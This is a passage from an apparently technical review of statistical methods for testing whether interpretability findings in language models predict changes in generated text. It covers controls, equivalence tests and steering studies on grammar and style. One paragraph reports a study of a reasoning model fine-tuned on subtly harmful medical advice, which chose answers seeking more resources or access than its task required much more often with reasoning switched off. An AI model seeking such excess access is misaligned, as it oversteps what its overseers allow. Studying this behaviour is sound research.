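With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is only just significant at the 5% level. A study that tests each of five features at the 1% level needs at least 99 controls per feature. Each control also needs as many texts as the feature, because having fewer would make the control's measured effect noisier and the ranking unfair.

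Researchers can also analyse all the conditions in one statistical model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives each condition a fixed effect and each question or group of questions a random effect. With two conditions, this reproduces Miller's paired and grouped standard errors. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for paired and grouped comparisons.

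Before trusting any interval, researchers should run the whole analysis on two sets of intact texts generated with different seeds. The true difference between these sets is zero, so the interval should exclude zero in about 5% of such comparisons. Kaplan ran this check on 40 versions of two models, and the interval excluded zero for 2 versions (5%).

### "No effect" and "too little data"

A result that isn't significant may mean that the feature has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to decide in advance on the smallest effect they care about. For the "which" feature, this might be 0.15 uses per text, half the predicted fall. They should record this threshold with the prediction, the number of prompts and the rules for excluding texts.

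Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, is a good example. The study measured how much answer quality falls when a model is made cheaper to run in various ways. Kaplan chose 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale as the smallest loss that would matter, and wrote a prediction for every condition into the analysis script before generating the answers. Without that record, readers could not see that two predictions had the right direction but were too small by a factor of about two.

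An equivalence test then reverses the usual burden of proof. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the effect is −0.15 or lower and the other against the possibility that it is +0.15 or higher. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. Four verdicts are possible:

| Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
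|---|---|---|---|
| −0.28 | −0.40 to −0.16 | −0.38 to −0.18 | An effect large enough to matter |
| −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 | −0.13 to −0.03 | A real effect, but too small to matter |
| −0.02 | −0.14 to +0.10 | −0.12 to +0.08 | No effect of the size that matters |
| −0.12 | −0.34 to +0.10 | −0.30 to +0.06 | Too little data |

The first result is also consistent with the predicted size of −0.3. An estimate of −0.9 with an interval from −1.1 to −0.7 would confirm the predicted direction but contradict the expected-rate calculation.

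Showing that an effect is absent usually takes more text than detecting one. If the ablation has no effect, both arms average 1.5, and the variance of the paired differences is also 1.5 at a correlation of 0.5. The equivalence test then needs about 570 pairs for an 80% chance of passing, nearly five times the 119 needed to detect the predicted fall.

If researchers can't collect that many, they should at least publish the smallest effect they had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Kaplan's study of drift does this. One of its models was a Qwen model that can reason before it answers, fine-tuned on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful. Kaplan asked it questions that tested whether it would seek more resources or access than its task required. With reasoning on, it gave the acceptable answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained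 only on correct advice (interval −3.2 to +1.4). The smallest detectable change was 3.2 points.

This would be a fairly informative null result, except that the same model gave the acceptable answer 30.4 points less often with reasoning switched off. Measurements of its activations had already shown a change that grew with the share of harmful advice. An equivalence test therefore applies only to the settings used to generate the texts.

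A null result can also come from a programming error. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), one direction found by an SAE in a small artificial model pointed the opposite way from the true feature, so the code pushed the activation the wrong way. The model's output stage then clipped the result, and a real steering effect was measured as exactly 0.0. The arm with a known effect could miss a sign error in a single feature, so steering each feature in both directions is a better check.

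### Many features, many measures and repeated looks

If researchers test 20 independent measures and the feature affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result must be significant at the 0.25% level, and the number of pairs required in the example rises from 119 to about 226. Naming one primary measure for each feature in advance avoids most of this increase.

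For hundreds of features, Bonferroni may discard too many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported effects that are false. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The researchers then report the effects with the $k$ smallest p-values. This method suits a search for candidates, where one false positive in twenty is acceptable, but a claim about one particular feature needs the stricter correction. According to the survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), statisticians could still develop better frameworks for testing circuits when researchers screen thousands of neurons.

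Neither correction removes the exaggeration that comes from choosing the best of many results. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour and found a drop of about 18 points in one of the two that changed most clearly. With newly written questions, the drop was 12 points. This is another reason to test a feature on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

Checking the results every 50 prompts and stopping as soon as they become significant also raises the risk of a false positive, since each check is another chance for one. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often researchers check. They are wider than ordinary intervals, but the best version needed only 357 samples to establish that a GPT-2 Small circuit of 13 attention heads recovers at least 95% of the model's behaviour on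 a name-completion task. A simpler version had not established this after 2,000. The basic method needs scores with fixed limits, so researchers would have to cap the count of "which" or use the share of sentences that contain the word.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

There is a precedent for this kind of testing in work on circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two were synthetic, in models that the researchers had compiled from known programs, and other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models. Three strict tests asked whether a circuit has the properties of an ideal one:

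- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a randomly added one. Because this means testing many connections, Shi and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction.

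Both synthetic circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing documentation in computer code passed only the minimality test. The circuits for completing a name and for choosing a later year, both in GPT-2 Small, failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the year circuit without making it a worse match for the full model.

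Two more flexible tests compared the candidate circuit with 100 random circuits. One required the candidate to match the full model more closely than at least 90% of them, and the other required its removal to do more damage. The name and year circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model. But when the random circuits could include the candidate's own connections, the documentation circuit no longer passed the removal test.

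These random circuits have the same role as control interventions in a text experiment, and the results show that the source of the controls matters a lot. The strict equivalence and independence tests assume that the circuit is ideal and reject that assumption only if there is enough evidence against it, so a circuit can pass because there was too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often this happens. Two one-sided tests avoid the problem because they require positive evidence that the difference is small. All of these circuit tests also score outputs such as a single next token, not longer texts.

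*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this the closest existing practice to its own recommendation, which is to test explanations against models with randomised weights. If a method finds an equally convincing "which" feature in such a model, the internal evidence is weak. This check doesn't work for the generated texts, because a model with random weights produces gibberish.

### What each combination of results supports

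In this table, "no" means that the effect passed an equivalence test. A result with too little data doesn't belong in any row.

| Next-token effect | Text effect | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature influences both. If the size is about right and the controls do less, the next-token finding predicted the text for these prompts and settings. |
| Yes | No | The feature influences the next token, but not this property of the text. Rare activity, the decoding rule or other wordings may have absorbed the effect. |
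| No | Yes | The feature acts by a route that the next-token test missed, such as planning, or the intervention disturbs the text generally. The controls help to decide which. |
| No | No | The feature doesn't drive this property in these conditions, though it may still be active when the property is present. |

The result in the second row can match the prediction. If the expected-rate calculation gave a fall of only 0.02 per text, the researchers predicted no meaningful change. Finding none counts against the claim that the feature controls the model's style, but it supports their method of calculating text effects from next-token effects.

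The first row is weaker evidence for the method than it may appear, because even a useless method would get the direction right about half the time if features were as likely to raise the count as to lower it. Success with one feature also can't show that next-token findings generally predict text.

### Testing the method across many features

To test the method, researchers take a set of features they did not use to develop it, predict each feature's effect on the text, and then measure those effects. Each feature is one observation. The rank correlation between predicted and observed effects shows how well the method ranks the features by effect. The slope of a line fitted to observed against predicted effects shows whether the predicted sizes are right. A slope of 0.5 would mean that text effects are typically half as large as predicted.

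About 85 features are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. But noise in the measured text effects lowers the correlation. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 across features, and the researchers use 34 prompts per feature, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 in the running example. Even perfect predictions would then have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured effects.

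The prediction also has to be more accurate than simpler ones. The expected-rate calculation includes how often each feature is active, and common features tend to have larger effects, so it will rank features correctly to some extent for that reason alone. If activation frequency by itself ranks them equally well, measuring next-token effects did not improve the prediction. Researchers should compute each prediction's correlation with the observed effects on the same held-out features, and bootstrap the features to get an interval for the difference.

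*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used the model's local sensitivity to predict how much each of 303 ablations in Pythia-410M would change next-token probabilities. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured changes. Activation strength alone achieved 0.896, which makes that result seem less remarkable. The difference of 0.101 is still clearly real, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.136, but the experiment measured only next-token probabilities, not generated text.

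*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* also used simple predictors as its baseline. It tried to predict how cleanly features steer, using 300 features in each of four models. Its predictions ranked held-out features better than activation frequency or strength did. It then steered new passages with features it had predicted to be clean or messy. The clean group did better on both measures in GPT-2 Small, but on only one in each of the other models. A prediction method can therefore work in one model and only partly in another, so the test should be repeated in several. These outcomes were also changes in logits and later features.

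*Look Before You Steer* measured generated text, recording for each feature the lowest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points over 100 prompts. The closeness of a feature's direction to its neighbours had a rank correlation of −0.55 with this strength across 73 features in Gemma-2-9B, and −0.29 across 88 features in the 2B model. Shuffling the measurements among the features 1,000 times showed how large a correlation chance could produce. This control can rule out chance, but it can't show that closeness predicts the strength better than a simple measure such as activation frequency. In a regression, closeness also predicted almost none of the variation in the required strength, so it could help researchers choose which features to try first but not how strongly to steer them.

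## What experiments on grammar and prose style have found

Several groups have altered neurons, SAE features or activation directions while a model generated text, then examined the text's grammar or style. None of their experiments includes every part of the test described so far. They had the clearest success with verb tense. There is much less evidence on punctuation and clause structure, although one study of commas and sentence length reports a striking result.

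### Neurons that respond to Melville

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, looked for neurons in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) that respond differently to literary prose and to an imitation of it. The literary prose was Herman Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* (1853), a story of about 14,000 words. GPT-4 wrote an imitation of the same length. Enkhbayar cut both into chunks of 512 tokens, averaged each neuron's activation over each chunk, and calculated an effect size for each neuron $i$:

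$$d_i = \frac{\mu_{\text{Melville},i} - \mu_{\text{GPT-4},i}}{s_i}$$

Here $\mu$ is the neuron's mean activation on one set of chunks and $s_i$ is the pooled standard deviation. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 differed significantly between the two texts. Some of the top neurons seemed easy to label. Three were most active on short words such as "said" and "took", and two on commas and conjunctions between clauses.

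Enkhbayar then altered neurons while the model continued three prompts for 250 tokens each, with a temperature of 0.85 and a top-p of 0.95. Ablating 50 neurons in layer 21 raised a style score from 0.793 to 0.997. In another condition, Enkhbayar took the 20 neurons in each layer that most favoured Melville and multiplied their activations by 2.5.

| Measure | Unaltered | Amplified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
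| Average word length | 5.24 | 4.62 | −12% |
| Average sentence length | 18.4 | 21.8 | +18% |
| Comma density | 3.8 | 5.2 | +37% |
| Semicolon density | 0.42 | 0.67 | +60% |

Enkhbayar concludes from the ablations that neurons which respond to literary prose may hinder the model from writing it. The experiment is weak evidence for this, but the idea is plausible, since Arad and colleagues found many features that respond to a word without promoting it.

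Part of the problem is the style score, which the paper describes only in its list of limitations, as a combination of short words, sentence length and comma density, with no weights given. A text could score well by repeating "and he sat, and he sat" without a full stop. Amplifying neurons also increased all three components, so the score should rise whether Enkhbayar removes neurons or strengthens them. These results don't contradict each other, because the two sets of neurons were different, but the same pattern would appear if any disturbance raised the score. Ablating random neurons would have tested this, but the paper reports no such control.

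The ablation results also vary too erratically to show a trend. Ablating one neuron lowered the score by 13%, ablating two left it unchanged, and ablating five lowered it by 8%. Ablating 10, 20 and 50 neurons raised it by 11%, 14% and 26%. When Enkhbayar ablated neurons in one, two, three or four layers at once, the score fell every time, by up to 21%. The abstract reports only the 26% improvement. With three prompts and no reported seeds or repeated runs, changes of this size could easily be sampling noise.

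Three texts of 250 tokens contain about 580 words. If the densities are rates per 100 words, which the paper doesn't specify, the 60% rise in semicolons is from about 2.4 to 3.9 across all three texts. The prompts also come from the story used to find the neurons. In the published sample for the first prompt, the unaltered model nearly reproduces Melville's next sentence, so the baseline is partly a memorised passage. Enkhbayar reports that the effect weakened from 25–30% to 15–20% on prompts with other settings and genres.

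The neuron statistics are also inconsistent. The text gives the largest effect size as 1.4, in layer 18, while two tables give it as 3.12, in layer 21. The list of the top 20 neurons includes none from layers 16, 17 or 23, although another table shows a neuron in each of these layers that is strong enough to make the list. The neuron whose removal did the most harm is missing too, even though Enkhbayar says the ablation test used the top ten.

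The paper's methods section sets a significance threshold of about $10^{-8}$, but the results use 0.05. With about 155 chunks on each side, a neuron needs an effect size of roughly 0.65 to pass the stricter threshold. If 83% of neurons (27,122) had passed it, the average effect size across all neurons would be at least 0.54, but the paper's table gives 0.45. The count must therefore come from the looser threshold, which about 1,600 neurons would pass by chance alone.

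The reported number of chunks doesn't match the described method either. A 14,000-word story is about 18,000 tokens. Chunks of 512 tokens that overlap by 128 would start every 384 tokens, giving about 47 chunks, but the paper reports 156. Starting a chunk every 128 tokens would give about 140, so the code may have used the overlap as the step. Neighbouring chunks would then share three-quarters of their text, and because the significance test treats chunks as independent, it would find far too many significant neurons.

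Many neurons probably respond differently to the two texts. However, the texts differ in author, century and vocabulary as well as style, so the different responses don't identify neurons for literary style. The changes in punctuation are worth checking. Repeating the study with 100 new prompts and 20 sets of random neurons would be feasible, since the whole study took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

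A repeat could also compare texts that have the same meaning but different syntax. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) created such pairs by having a language model rewrite each text with the opposite syntax, turning long, nested sentences into short ones or the reverse. A separate prompt changed only the vocabulary. Neurons that distinguish the two versions in a syntax pair are more likely to respond to syntax, because both versions have the same subject matter.

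### Steering tense and aspect

*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* has stronger evidence, though for verbs and not for clause structure. Tense places an event in the past, present or future. Aspect indicates whether it is ongoing or completed, as in "she is driving" and "she has driven". The researchers labelled 1,543 sentences and recorded the activations of two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each category $w$, such as the past tense, they computed a direction from the activations $h_w$ of its sentences:

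$$\tilde{h}_w = \frac{\text{Cov}(h_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}(h_w)}{\lVert \text{Cov}(h_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}(h_w) \rVert}$$

The steering direction for a category is the category's average activation, adjusted by the (pseudo-)inverse of the covariance. The adjustment gives less weight to directions in which sentences of the same category vary a lot. The steering direction is not an SAE feature, but researchers can steer with it in the same way. At each generation step, they added a multiple of it to the activation at the last position in one layer.

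They tested three tasks with greedy decoding. The model had to write any sentence, repeat a given sentence after two examples of repetition, or change a sentence's tense or aspect as the examples did. In the second and third tasks, the examples called for one form while the steering pushed towards another. To score each output, they ran it through the model without steering and applied a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. This scoring method follows *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), which looked for SAE features of grammatical concepts in many languages. An output without a verb, or with heavy repetition, counted as a failure.

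When the models could write any sentence, steering produced the target tense in 94% of outputs from Llama and 96% from Qwen. Aspect was harder to steer, with success rates of 66% in Llama and 51% in Qwen. When the examples called for another form, success ranged from 18% for aspect in both models to 73% for tense in Qwen. These are the best results from a search over all layers and many steering strengths, so they would probably be somewhat lower on new prompts. They may also include sentences that would have had the target tense without steering. But the same prompts produced past, present or future sentences depending on the steering direction, which a general disturbance couldn't explain.

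The steering changed more than the verbs. One unsteered sentence was "The sun is shining brightly in the sky", which is already in the present tense. When steered towards the present tense, the model instead wrote about a 25-year-old student at a university in the United States. All three published present-tense examples begin "I am a 25-year-old" and contain a relative clause with "who", while none of the corresponding unsteered sentences does. A researcher who counted only relative clauses in these examples could have labelled the present-tense direction as a feature for relative clauses.

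The researchers used BERTScore to measure how much steering changed the content. BERTScore compares two texts using another model's representations and is close to 1 when they mean the same thing. The average similarity between steered and unsteered outputs was 0.56 when the model chose the sentence, 0.69 when it was asked to repeat one and 0.77 when it was asked to change the tense or aspect. Prompts that constrain the content therefore help keep it stable, but they also make steering less effective.

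When the researchers subtracted the direction for the sentence's original tense or aspect as well as adding the target's, success fell by an average of 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen, and the property they were not steering changed more often. Most of these losses disappeared when they removed only the part of the activation that lay along the original direction.

The effect of steering also depended on when it was applied. The model had to repeat "It is snowing." while the researchers steered it towards the past tense. Steering only at the token before the verb gave "It was snowing." Steering throughout generation gave "It was a day", and steering from the first token of the verb changed nothing. This suggests steering the "which" feature only at positions where a relative clause could begin. The researchers examined only three examples for each of two tasks, so other constructions may behave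 differently.

### Part-of-speech features in artificial languages

Directions for tense worked, but an early SAE study found grammatical features that had no effect. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained very small models on three languages with known rules: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions, and a fragment of English with ten words for each part of speech and no relative clauses. The models obeyed the rules in over 99% of the strings they generated.

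Some SAE features closely matched parts of speech in the grammar. One feature's activation correlated at 0.985 with whether the current word was an adjective, and another's correlated at 0.999 with whether it was an adverb. In this grammar only a noun can follow an adjective, so the adjective feature should make nouns more likely. Menon and colleagues had the model write freely from a start marker while they clamped this feature to each of 11 values, from its largest activation down to the negative of that value. The counts of each part of speech in the output and the share of grammatical sentences did not visibly change.

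The arithmetic model gave the same result. It had a feature that was active when the sequence needed exactly one more expression. Menon and colleagues gave the model sequences that needed one, two, four or eight more expressions. The model wrote the correct number of expressions each time, whatever value they gave the feature.

The adjective feature came from an SAE that could use up to 128 features at once to describe a 128-dimensional activation. With so many active features, others could easily carry the same information, so changing one may not stop the model from recognising an adjective. The SAEs in large models use far fewer features relative to the size of the activation. The null result is therefore a reason not to infer an effect from a correlation, but it doesn't show that SAE features usually lack effects. Cho and colleagues later found next-token effects in most of the layers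 they tested in ordinary models.

Menon and colleagues then trained SAEs to find features that do affect the output, by adding a penalty to the training objective. If $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the SAE features at two similar tokens, $g$ is the rest of the model, which turns them into logits, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the penalty is the mean squared difference between

$$g(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda) g(l_2)$$

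The penalty is small when mixing the features of two tokens mixes the logits in the same proportion. With these SAEs, the interventions had the predicted effects. Clamping adjective features to high values produced more nouns, and doing the same to verb features produced fewer verbs, because a verb can't follow a verb in this grammar. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the mix of parts of speech moved clearly away from normal.

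The researchers link this loss to the difficulty of separating properties that always occur together in the training data. Clamping may also be responsible, because it switches the adjective feature on even after nouns and verbs, so the model may write a noun where one is ungrammatical. Scaling the feature instead would show how much of the loss comes from clamping.

The penalty also limited which features the SAEs could learn. They learned features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, but no interpretable ones in the bracket and arithmetic languages. Menon and colleagues explain that the penalty favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output. In their English fragment, the same words can follow an adjective, verb or adverb wherever it appears. What can follow a noun depends on whether it is the subject or the object, which the model needs attention to determine, and attention is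 far from linear. A feature for closing a relative clause would also depend on earlier words, so this method might miss it.

### SAE features in ordinary language models

More recent work has altered SAE features in models trained on natural text. *WriteSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a running memory that the model updates with each token. The study selected features active at sentence boundaries, amplified them and counted newlines in the output. Over 40 prompts, fivefold amplification reduced newlines from an average of 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, a 33% fall (p = 0.001).

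This is close to the test needed for the "which" feature, because the study chose features from internal evidence, generated text and counted something specific in it. As a control, it amplified random features tenfold, matched for dose. This raised the number of newlines above the baseline, so the fall seen with the boundary features was not simply a response to any disturbance. However, the boundary features' effect also mostly disappeared at tenfold amplification, so a control at fivefold, where their effect was largest, would be more informative.

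It is also unclear what the fall in newlines means for the prose. Someone who knew only that the features are active at sentence boundaries might have predicted more newlines. A model that switches from lists or dialogue to ordinary paragraphs will write fewer newlines without changing its syntax. Counting sentences and list items would help show whether the syntax changed or only the layout.

*WriteSAE* used the same procedure with ten features that were more active on proper nouns than on other words. But the largest difference in average activation was only 0.0047, about a tenth of the difference for the boundary features. A difference this small gave little reason to expect an effect on names, so this was not a fair second test.

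Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a feature that seems closer to clause structure. To learn what distinguishes machine-written text from human text, they ran both kinds through Gemma-2-2B, added up each SAE feature's activation over the whole text and trained classifiers on the totals. Since longer texts tend to have larger totals, some features may partly detect length. That feature, 3608 in layer 16, was one of the best general detectors of text from modern models, although it did worse than chance on some older ones. It activated most strongly on excessively complex text.

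*Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* then steered with the feature by adding $\lambda A_{\max}\mathbf{d}$ to the activations, where $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction and $A_{\max}$ is its largest activation in a reference dataset. GPT-4o then described how the text changed. According to its descriptions, the model wrote short, choppy sentences with little subordination when $\lambda$ was −2 or lower, and overly complex sentences with many clauses when $\lambda$ was 2 or higher.

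The evidence for this is GPT-4o's description, not a count of clauses. If clause counts confirmed it, this would be the clearest example so far of an SAE feature controlling syntactic density. However, a value of 2 adds twice the largest activation in the reference data, and at values between 0.5 and 1.5, GPT-4o described the balance of sentence complexity as natural. The feature may therefore change sentence complexity only when pushed well beyond its normal range, where steering could simply be damaging the text.

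The feature's label is also uncertain. People who read the passages that activate it most strongly described it as responding to badly placed symbols and words in scientific text, such as brackets and "neighbourhood". Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, links it to mathematical expressions. Researchers could resolve much of this uncertainty by parsing the steered texts, counting subordinate clauses, and comparing the counts with those from texts steered with random features at equal strength.

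Another recent experiment has better controls but doesn't generate text. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) looks for SAE features that respond to grammatical errors. It ablates the candidates and, for comparison, the same number of random features, then measures the change in the model's loss on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. To pass, the candidates must affect the loss on the ungrammatical sentences but not on the grammatical ones, which rules out a general loss of fluency. But the researchers supply the sentences, so the test can't show whether the model would write more errors after the ablation.

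### Narrative features tested on single tokens

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to write long fiction, using about 6,000 public-domain books and plans for each book. They then used a language model to list recurring patterns in 3,600 generated samples and searched for SAE features active where these patterns occur.

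To test a feature, the researchers took a context from the generated text and chose two possible next words, one that fits the feature's label and one that doesn't. For a feature about conflict, the words might be "conflict" and "peace". They measured the difference between the two words' logits, and called the amount it fell when they removed the feature the support score. Each trace in the table is a short stretch of text with one such test.

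| Label | Mean support score | Traces supporting the label |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | +0.847 | 79% of 24 |
| Immediate threat | +0.527 | 83% of 24 |
| Investigating a hidden truth | +0.142 | 62% of 32 |
| Survival at a cost | +0.138 | 61% of 64 |
| Secret or uncanny discovery | +0.018 | 44% of 32 |
| General explanatory paragraphs | +0.016 | 53% of 216 |

The conflict feature has a sizeable effect: a score of 0.847 more than doubles the odds of the matching word against the other. Only the conflict and threat features have clearly more supporting traces than expected by chance. The traces come from candidates that had already passed a causal test, so these figures are probably better than they would be on fresh examples. The group of related features in the last row is the closest to a style of prose, but its effect is almost zero. Zierstek and colleagues acknowledge that this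 group doesn't behave like a single concept.

The study evaluates whole chapters, but only to compare models and to check how well the text follows the plan. It doesn't report what happens to a chapter when the researchers remove or amplify a feature. They already have most of what they need to test this, including 360 prompts and a benchmark that checks whether the opening situation develops into a problem for the characters. They could ablate the conflict feature, generate the first chapters again and see whether the pass rate falls further than when they ablate random features.

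### The experiments compared

None of these studies reports a count of relative or subordinate clauses before and after changing a feature.

| Study | Model | Prompts, sampling and seeds | Controls | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkhbayar | GPT-2 Medium | 3 prompts, sampled; no seeds reported | No random neurons reported | Short words, sentence length, commas, semicolons | Score up 26% after ablating 50 neurons; commas up 37% after amplifying others |
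| *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B | Three tasks; greedy, so no seeds needed | Several target tenses and aspects for the same prompts | Probe applied to the finished sentence | In free sentences, 94–96% success for tense and 51–66% for aspect; topic often changed |
| Menon and colleagues | Very small models of artificial languages | English test: free generation from a start marker | A range of clamp values, including zero | Shares of parts of speech; grammaticality | No visible effect with ordinary SAEs; predicted shifts with the added penalty, but grammaticality fell |
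| *WriteSAE* | Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 40 prompts | Random features amplified 10 times | Newlines per 400 tokens | Down 33% at 5 times; back towards the baseline at 10 times |
| Kuznetsov and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Number of prompts not given in the main text | No random features in the main text | Descriptions by GPT-4o | Choppy or overly complex sentences at twice the largest normal activation |
| Zierstek and colleagues | 14-billion-parameter fiction model | Fixed contexts; no new text | A contrasting word | Difference between two logits | Support scores from 0.016 to 0.847; no text effect measured |

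## Whether internal findings predict behaviour better than simpler evidence

Even if altering a feature changes the text as predicted, someone who never looked inside the model might have made the same prediction. For example, anyone who reads a legal prompt full of *which*-clauses will expect more of them in the answer. To show that an internal finding improves prediction, researchers have to compare it with simpler evidence: the prompt and the model's answer, the results of trying other prompts, or a plain classifier fitted to the activations without interpreting them.

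Several studies make such comparisons, and most score the predictions by AUC (also written AUROC). If a method gives each case a score $s$, then

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big)$$

where $x^+$ is a random case in which the event happened and $x^-$ is a random case in which it didn't. Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Reading the transcript

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tools that read activations help an AI agent predict how a model will behave. It uses CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and finds its cause by editing the prompt.

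In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, although it returns values from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

CHIVE works in four steps:

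1. The model under study writes 30 responses to each prompt. The main evaluation used 4,714 prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 flags an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
3. An Opus agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new responses each time. Another model answers the fixed question for every response.
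4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because they describe edits the agent had chosen to try. They also removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't replicate. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

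A predictor agent then read the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In three further conditions, it could also call one tool up to five times:

- An SAE listed the 15 most active features, with their labels, at up to 32 tokens per call.
- A natural-language autoencoder described the activation at each chosen token in ordinary English.
- An activation oracle, a model trained to interpret activations, answered the agent's questions about a stretch of the transcript.

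The table gives the AUC for three different predictor agents.

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the model under study. When Opus was allowed more or fewer calls and tokens, it scored between 0.012 below and 0.004 above its transcript-only score, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero. Claude Fable 5 tuned each tool's prompts and settings overnight and found no improvement. With this many claims, the test would probably have detected a gain of several hundredths.

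### Why the tools did not help

The agents did use the tools' output, and it sometimes improved their predictions. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt required the chatbot to reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's output showed no sign that Gemma was distinguishing models that generate text from models that only encode it. The agent lowered its estimated probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25, and the claim was false.

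In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. From the transcript alone, the agent gave a probability of 0.56 that changing this default would change the answer, and it did. Xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about naming famous streamers. After reading them, the agent lowered its estimate to 0.32, which made its prediction wrong.

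The tool usually described both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues searched the autoencoder's output for explicit statements that the detail caused the behaviour, and found them for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. On their own, these hints predicted whether a claim was true with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for reading the transcript on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by 0.001, so nearly all the useful information in them was already in the transcript.

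The tools also made Opus more likely to reject claims, whether true or false. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. When Opus found no trace of a cause in the activations, it tended to conclude that there wasn't one.

### What the null result leaves untested

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded ablation and steering because a predictor that can intervene could come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict. The null result therefore does not directly apply to ablation and steering, which give the best evidence about a feature's effect, or to circuits and downstream connections. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that recovering causes may require the model's weights or circuits. The information may also be in the activations but missed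 by current tools.

The claims are also about editing prompts. A feature's activity might help predict the effect of ablating the feature even if it is a poor guide to the effect of editing the prompt. All the true claims involve changes of at least 50 percentage points in a yes-or-no behaviour. A reader of the transcript might be worse at predicting a much smaller effect, such as a 20% fall in the rate of "which". Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

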